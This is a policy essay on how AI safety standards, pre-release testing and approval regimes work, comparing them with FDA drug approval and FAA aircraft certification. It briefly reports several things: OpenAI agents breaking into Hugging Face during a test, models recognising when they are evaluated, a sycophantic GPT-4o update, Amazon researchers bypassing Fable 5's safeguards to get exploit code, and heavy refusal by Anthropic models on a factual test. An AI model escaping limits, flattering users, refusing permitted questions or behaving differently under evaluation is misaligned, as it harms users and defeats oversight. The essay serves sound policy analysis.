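A developer that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can also withdraw it. A law can remove that choice by requiring every developer in a market to meet the same minimum safety requirements and prove that it does. These requirements have two parts. The standard defines what a developer must show, for example that its model gives a novice no useful help with a biological weapon. The testing rules set who checks, when they check, and what happens if the model fails.

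The same standard can come with different tests. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, buys some from dealers to check them. In Europe, an approval authority must pass a new type of car before anyone can sell it. Under the American system, an unsafe car can reach the road before an official notices, while under the European one, a slow authority can delay a good car.

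### Who writes the standards

AI companies write some of the standards themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, publishes reports on testing for dangerous capabilities. Its members know the models better than any official does, but companies face no penalty for ignoring the reports.

The main American public body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It writes guidance but cannot force anyone to follow it. The government recently renamed NIST's AI testing unit from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI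 incident practices*. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access a task needs, and to restart a training run only when senior managers accept the risk. This advice would have been relevant to OpenAI in July.

In Europe, two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for risky uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, but they missed their 2025 deadline. A company that follows an officially accepted standard is presumed to comply with the law, so these standards matter more than American guidance. For the most powerful models, the European Commission chose a faster route and appointed independent experts, who finished a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

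The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers that sign it must assess their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must report the results to the Commission's AI Office and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. They may continue to develop or release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, by criteria they choose themselves. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, though xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the EU's AI Act in some other way.

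Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed that industry write an enforceable code under a government agency's supervision. One of its models is NERC, a body led by the electricity industry that writes rules to prevent blackouts. Those rules were voluntary until Congress allowed federal regulators to enforce them, after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

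### When a floor lifts every company

A minimum quality standard improves the worst product on the market, and Uri Ronnen showed in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) that it can also improve the best. In his model, two companies each choose a quality and then a price. Better quality costs more to develop, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for it. The companies choose different qualities because identical products would start a price war. When a law forces the company with the worse product to improve it, its competitor also improves, to regain part of the quality lead that let it charge more.

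The size of the effect depends on the details. Suppose that development costs rise with the square of quality and that buyers' willingness to pay is spread evenly. The model then gives these results, with the better company's quality and price and the weaker company's profit each set at 100 before the law:

| Floor | Weaker company's quality | Better company's quality | Better company's price | Weaker company's profit |
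|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 24 | 24 | 101 | 96 | 93 |
| 38 | 38 | 104 | 86 | 0 |

Buyers gain from both floors because products improve and the company with the better product lowers its price. But doubling the worst quality raises the best by only 4%. If the floor is above 38, the weaker company cannot recover its costs and leaves the market. Carlo Scarpa found in 1998 that with three companies, a minimum standard can lower the best quality on offer, so the number of companies at the AI frontier matters here too.

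The better company in Ronnen's model improves only because buyers can see quality and will pay for it. That may be true of an AI model that leaks less customer data, but it is not true of protection against a shared catastrophe. There, the better company has no commercial reason to exceed the minimum standard, and the minimum can become the most that any company does.

The form of the test can make this more likely. If every model that passes gets the same mark, buyers cannot tell a narrow pass from an easy one, but published scores would show the difference. Brookings wants the standard to have higher tiers so that the market rewards companies for exceeding the minimum. Companies may also have less incentive to exceed it if passing the test protects them from lawsuits. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation would not give them that protection.

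A standard can shut out small companies because testing has a fixed cost. A $20 million testing program would cost 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers. Exempt developers are rivals outside the standard, though weak ones as long as dangerous models stay expensive to build.

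### How long companies tested before any floor existed

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models for serious risks, down from months. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 after about six months of testing, and one tester said some dangerous capabilities took two months to find. METR, an outside group, had access to early versions of o3 for about three weeks before OpenAI released it in April 2025.

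Automation can shorten testing without reducing safety work, so a shorter test period does not prove that the tests got worse. But automation cannot explain why METR, an outside group, had only three weeks, because OpenAI decided when to give it access. The report rests on anonymous sources, but it is fairly good evidence that racing shortened the tests, and no law at the time required a minimum test period.

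Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

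Each company had reason to look for the other's faults and the skill to find them, which few paid auditors can match. Both also published findings favorable to the other. But the models were already on sale, neither company could delay the other's release, and either could end the exercise at any time.

### One model from release to recall and back

The closest the United States has come to a compulsory safety decision involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organizations could use because it has fewer safeguards against hacking. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards before it released Fable 5.

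Researchers at Amazon found a way around them and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

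Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next two weeks. The company tested eight other models, including a Chinese one and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

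The account comes mostly from Anthropic, which lost the argument on 12 June. If it is accurate, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because of a capability that weaker products already had. Anthropic objected at the time that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new models. It still supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the law was fair and transparent.

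Nobody had published a standard for how serious a method of bypassing the safeguards must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored close to zero on the first measure. It was also unclear what the government was testing for. Bove (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a term that could cover more than safety.

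The episode also treated competitors unevenly, though less than it first appeared, since DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Recalling only one company's model sends customers to its rivals, which limiting every comparable model would avoid.

### Which authorities can stop a release

CAISSI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, mostly for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route, a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to qualify. The same section rules out using the order to create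 any compulsory license or clearance.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had settled the details of the voluntary tests, but they were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Secret results may help the developer fix its model, but they do not reassure a competitor, and neither do the Accord's unpublished audits.

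CAISSI is also tiny. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent head. Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases over the next 12 months average $10 million every 75 minutes.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release and has no more legal power over them. Voluntary testing can still improve a model. Anthropic says the two institutes materially improved the security of its systems after they looked for ways around its safeguards. Such testing works best on faults that a company wants to fix and can fix without delaying the release.

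The European Union has the strongest general power over AI models now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so it will usually act after the European public has access.

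California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes an Illinois measure that requires annual third-party audits and that OpenAI recommended as a template for Massachusetts. All three states can penalize a company that breaks these rules, but none can block the release of a model for being too dangerous.

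New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Such laws stop companies from lowering their standards, which is useful when rivals are racing, but they require nothing new of companies that already comply.

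Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make review before release compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the NSA its model, with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If the bill had already been law, Anthropic would have had to submit Fable 5 by about 10 April to be sure of meeting its June release date.

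| Authority | Is testing compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and the June executive order | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the developer must evaluate the model | It can restrict or withdraw a model, usually after release |
| California, New York and Illinois | Mostly disclosure, with audits in Illinois | No |
| US export controls | No | In effect, as with Fable 5, though not designed for it |
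| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Yes, by the NSA | Yes, if the agency acts in time |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Yes, by the developer and an outside evaluator | Yes, on listed grounds |

### Anthropic's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why his company, Anthropic, now wants more than the state disclosure laws it had supported. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify regulating AI like aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

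An independent evaluator would then review the developer's report on these risks, with access to the unredacted text and the most capable models. It could publish its disagreements freely, apart from trade secrets and other confidential information. A government agency could act on any of four findings:

1. The developer did not complete or publish the required reports.
2. The evaluator was not independent or competent.
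3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The remedies range from fines to a ban on further models until the developer corrects the fault, and limits on models already in use. The third ground bears most directly on racing. A company that gave its testers only a few days to meet a launch date could be stopped from launching, and competitors under the same rule could not gain by shortening their own testing.

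Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it would need one of the four findings. That would protect developers from political favoritism, and it would probably have prevented the Fable 5 order, since Amazon's report was neither the developer's assessment nor a formal evaluation. But if a real danger came to light after release, the agency would have to wait for an evaluator. Another option would require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders for emergencies.

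OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, also relies on an outside evaluator, but one that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute adds that most of what such a regime needs, including defined thresholds and organizations to do the assessing, does not exist yet. Without them, a power to block releases would be weak, because a court would want to know which standard the model had failed.

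### What a release test misses

A minimum standard for safety work does not limit how fast companies move, and it may encourage them to move faster. In the example of two companies and a market worth 100, a company that speeds up alone expects 76 if doing so carries a 5% risk. If a new standard cuts that risk to 2%, the company expects 78.4, so it gains slightly more from racing than before.

The companies in Gan's model also speed up when each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety research. Because that research has diminishing returns, five times the computing power makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If the companies kept their old speed, the requirement would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to roughly 46%. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 53.6%. A common rule on speed lowers it to about 6% on its own and to 4.1% with the same safety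 requirement, so in this model a minimum safety share complements a speed limit but is a poor substitute for one.

Testing before release also comes too late for anything that happens inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models, which a government examiner waiting for the finished product would not yet have tested. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and Anthropic's proposal would include riskier internal models in a public report every six months. Both measures inform outsiders, but neither sets a standard for internal deployment.

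Models can also notice that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. This does not prove that models behave better when they recognize a test, but it makes a clean result harder to trust, especially in tests for deception, where a model that intended to deceive would have a strong reason to behave well.

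Companies can also prepare for tests. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a popular public ranking, where it came second. The version Meta released was later ranked far lower. That ranking measured popularity, but a developer facing a known safety test would be tempted to do the same. One defense is to keep the questions secret. Scale AI and CAISSI have built a set of 600 chemistry questions that no model has seen, because models "overfit" to widely shared tests, a Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). An agency could keep the questions secret and still publish the scores, which competitors need to trust one another, but Washington currently publishes neither.

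If developers choose and pay their evaluators, as under the White House Accord, evaluators compete for their business, and the least demanding may win the most work. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Good evidence for that remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to recheck some readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants were just within the limit when they were well above it. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant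 falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smokestack emissions, and only a few organizations can do it, so assigning them at random would achieve little until there are more.

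## Approval before sale in medicines and aviation

Companies that make medicines or airliners have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a product, and some people want the same for AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research behind today's AI, wants an approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines. Amodei prefers to copy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Drugmakers and aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, so their history is a fair test of whether requiring approval stops companies from sacrificing safety to save time.

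### What a drug company has to prove

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent and sold it without a safety test, which no law required. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress ordered companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

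Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, but about 20,000 Americans took it anyway because companies could give experimental drugs to doctors with almost no restrictions. *Orphans in the Market* explains that the drug only had to carry a label saying it was for investigation.

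Since 1962 a company has had to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA agrees, however long that takes. The agency also sees the plan for human trials before they start and can stop the trials or require changes to them. The trials usually have three phases, and the last column shows the FDA's estimates of how many drugs pass each one.

| Phase | People who take the drug | Main question | Drugs that move on |
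|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose is safe? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work, and what are the rarer side effects? | 25% to 30% |

On these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. A company whose drug succeeds then applies for approval, and FDA reviewers reanalyse its data. After approval, the company needs the agency's consent for major changes to how it makes the drug or what it claims the drug does.

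### Why drug companies still race

Requiring approval for medicines did not make it less valuable to be first. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and trials use up much of that time, so each month a company saves in testing can mean another month of sales before copies appear. Since 1984, US law has restored some of the lost time, but not all of it.

In 2014 Regeneron and Sanofi were racing Amgen to sell a new kind of cholesterol drug. They paid $67.5 million for a voucher that another company had earned by developing a treatment for a rare childhood disease. The voucher cut the FDA's target for reviewing their drug from ten months to six, and they reached the market in July 2015, about five weeks before Amgen. They still had to finish their trials, so the race shifted to getting a faster review, which they could buy without selling an untested drug.

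The COVID-19 vaccines were a harder test, because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election. That September, the chief executives of nine competing companies promised not to apply to the FDA until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. In October, the FDA asked for about two months of follow-up on at least half the participants. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received authorization three weeks later. The companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases and building production lines before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They gave up little by making the pledge, since it mostly repeated what the FDA required and they needed the public to trust the vaccines.

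In the two-company example, approval can deter haste even if the regulator catches only half of hasty products, as long as rejection leaves a company behind its rival. At a 5% risk, a company that speeds up while its rival takes care expects 76, compared with 50 if both take care. If a rejected company ends up with 20, the share the slower company had, speeding up is worth only 48, so care is the better choice. But if the rejected company can fix its product quickly and still take an even share, speeding up is worth 63, and approval no longer deters it.

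Drugmakers prepare carefully for approval partly because a failed application can mean another trial lasting years. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks of the government's order. An AI developer has little reason to prepare carefully for its first attempt unless rejection would delay it much longer than that.

### What approval cost

American drugmakers introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used data from the 15 years before the 1962 law to predict the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. His equation predicted 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the entire drop to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they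 saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

Fifteen years of data are not much support for that conclusion. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but nobody can know whether introductions would have recovered without the law. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If that ratio would have stayed the same without the law, the law cut American introductions by about 54%, which is less than the 66% estimated from Peltzman's equation but still large.

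Later writers dispute how much regulation holds back invention. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes regulation as unlikely to be an important cause of the more recent shortage of new drugs, and cites evidence that higher standards encourage more innovative ones. *Need for NAMs* reports a similar argument that strict rules make companies choose more carefully which drugs to develop. But Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of the COVID-19 vaccines brought "unprecedented net benefits", which implies that ordinary approval times can mean losing very large benefits.

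Peltzman's article left out the law's effects on safety, which he treated in a separate study, so it cannot show whether the law was worthwhile overall. It is more useful as evidence about speed. He counted fewer new products as a loss, while Amodei wants progress to slow down. If Peltzman is even roughly right, an approval law can slow a whole industry at once, though it delays good products along with bad ones.

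### Deadlines and safety

Companies and patients complained about the delays, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency now aims to decide most applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

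In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with the rest. They published a correction after the FDA found errors in their data. In the corrected results, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the most severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

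That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially. Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, was one of the drugs approved near a deadline. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covered a longer period and again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. It suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions about warnings and labels. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no reliable link between last-minute approvals and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist,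 so both sides had a position to defend.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but deadlines clearly put regulators under some of the pressure that approval is supposed to take off companies. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would let an AI developer go ahead if the reviewing agency missed its deadline. Congress abandoned the same arrangement for medicines in 1962, and the bill's deadline is much shorter than the one used then.

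### How an airliner gets its certificate

Certifying a new type of airliner takes roughly five to nine years.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which safety rules the design must meet, adding special conditions for features that the rules did not foresee.
2. They agree on a plan for showing that the design meets each rule, by calculation, ground test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer's engineers do the work. FAA specialists check part of it, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft too.
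4. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. It approves the factory separately, and each aeroplane also needs its own certificate.
5. The manufacturer needs approval for later changes to the design, and the FAA can order airlines to repair a fault or stop flying.

Aviation rules require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

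The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. Under a system in full use since 2009, the manufacturer selects and manages these employees. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

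Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Certification is part of the reason, but over the same decades jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, airlines fitted devices that warn of mountains and other aircraft, and independent investigators published the causes of crashes. Passengers in some countries still face many times the risk of those in others, although their airlines fly the same certified aircraft, so maintenance, training and air traffic control must explain much of the difference.

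### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing dropped the idea of a new design and six weeks later launched the 737 MAX, which updated an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967 and gave it new engines.

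The update was faster partly because the unchanged parts of a revised design can stay under older certification rules. Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training was required.

The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down again, acting on a reading from a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far and work at low speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change when those officials were setting training requirements. MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manual, and the FAA certified the aircraft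 in March 2017. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, part of the flight-control software, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew lost control, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA estimated in December that without a fix there might be 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157. China stopped flights the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA, which had approved the design, followed on 13 March, and US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX again until November 2020.

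A House of Representatives committee concluded in September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing's 737 MAX programme under intense pressure to save time and money and to avoid simulator training for pilots. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a simulated MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees meant to represent the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but other inquiries support much of it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did checks on the FAA's behalf.

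The inquiries did not blame the race alone. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and mistakes by mechanics and crew. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found that the FAA had followed its procedures, and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have led to closer scrutiny. If so, the weakness lay in the certification system as a whole.

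Requiring approval before sale left the reward for being ahead in place but changed how Boeing pursued it. Boeing chose a design that needed less new approval, and its contracts gave it a reason to keep the regulator from requiring extra pilot training. Under a similar law, an AI developer could present a new model as an update of one already approved.

Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and protecting their employees who act for the FAA from interference. The FAA also kept its authority over production. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025.

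### What approval depends on

Both regulators can specify the result they want. A drug trial can count heart attacks, and an engineer can calculate how often a part will fail. No equivalent measure exists for loss of control of AI. Daniel Carpenter, who led the deadline studies, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, because nobody can yet reliably estimate the odds of the harms and the product is hard to define. The government had the same difficulty in June 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it was in effect licensing models although nobody, including the officials, knew the requirements. He expected it to refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed.

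A pill also has the same chemistry ten years after the FDA approves it, but AI developers change their models after release, and customers connect them to new tools. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposed design for approving frontier models. The FDA lets the makers of such devices describe planned changes and the tests for them in advance, and then make those changes without applying again. This works for software that reads scans because it has one task to test, but a general-purpose model has thousands, and an improvement in one may create a danger in another.

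Regulators also need people who can tell when a company is wrong. FDA reviewers know pharmacology and statistics as well as the applicants do, but the FAA had fewer than 50 staff overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The federal government has even less expertise in AI. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, which own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Charging companies fees can help pay for expertise. In 2008 the FDA expected to spend about $680 million on reviewing new drugs, with company fees covering about half. The government's AI testing unit has $10 million a year. But drug companies got review deadlines in return for their fees.

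The main strength of requiring approval is that it controls who can sell in a market. Airbus cannot sell to American airlines without the FAA's consent, so the rule reaches foreign competitors that no American agreement would bind. The government can also stop an American AI model, as it showed with an 18-day shutdown in June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A foreign model that people download and run themselves is much harder to stop, because there may be no seller for the government to block.

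The biggest difference between AI and drugs or aircraft is that a company can put its own AI model to work before the model is approved for sale. An unapproved drug earns its maker nothing, and an uncertified airliner cannot carry paying passengers. Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, so a developer barred from selling a model could still use it to help build the next one, and might keep its lead despite losing sales.

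The FDA's control over trials is therefore a closer model for AI than its control over sales. Before 1962, drug companies decided who would take an experimental drug, and AI companies now have similar freedom with experimental models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of most new AI rules. He still thinks that requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one is more practical than banning self-improving AI, which nobody has defined clearly. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them, and no regulator has an answer yet.

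### An FDA or an FAA for AI

Hinton says a company may spend about a billion dollars persuading the FDA that a drug is safe, and that AI companies should make at least that sort of effort, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same article, AI analyst Alan al-Qareh replies that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He argues that under a slow licensing process, AI models would be obsolete by the time they were approved, and only the richest companies could afford to apply. He favors compulsory insurance instead.

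The billion-dollar cost is the weak point of Hinton's comparison. Most of that money pays for years of watching patients, while an AI evaluator can run thousands of tests in a day. But some dangers may appear only after millions of people have used a model for months, and quick tests would miss them. The six months Al-Qareh cites are partly a result of the race, since models would stay current for longer if every developer had to wait. His point about smaller companies is stronger, since the usual exemption for small developers would not help a company trying to reach the frontier.

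Another dispute is about who should hold the power. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) takes Trump's claim to be the only guardrail AI needs as evidence that the White House would control any new agency, and he wants independent bodies to set standards and audit companies. Hassabis's proposal goes partway toward that independence. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that AI companies would pay for and the US government would back, with independent experts holding most board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Hassabis would apply this to foreign models too, but has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit them.

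An industry-funded body might hire experts more easily than a government office could. But it would depend on the companies it judged, and the 737 MAX inquiries show how that can go wrong. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated products. He also wants the FDA to work faster, because he expects AI to produce more new medicines than the agency can handle.

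Supporters of approval argue that compensation is no use after a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called for Congress to create a licensing system before Anthropic sold its shares. *Certified Safe* also favours approval, but says regulators need to complete several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

The bills now in circulation are much weaker than the rules for medicines. A drug company has to prove to the FDA that its product is safe before selling it. A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government would have to prove the danger,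 and the model would stay on sale if it couldn't. A drug company that hurries its tests has less evidence to offer and is less likely to get approval, whereas hurried tests of an AI model could leave the government with less evidence to take to court.

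## Legal limits on the speed of development

An AI company barred from selling a model can still use it to build the next one, so some proposals would limit development itself. No law in force in the United States or the European Union does this. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it sets no maximum. The state laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require safety policies, reports and audits, but do not limit how fast companies can train models.

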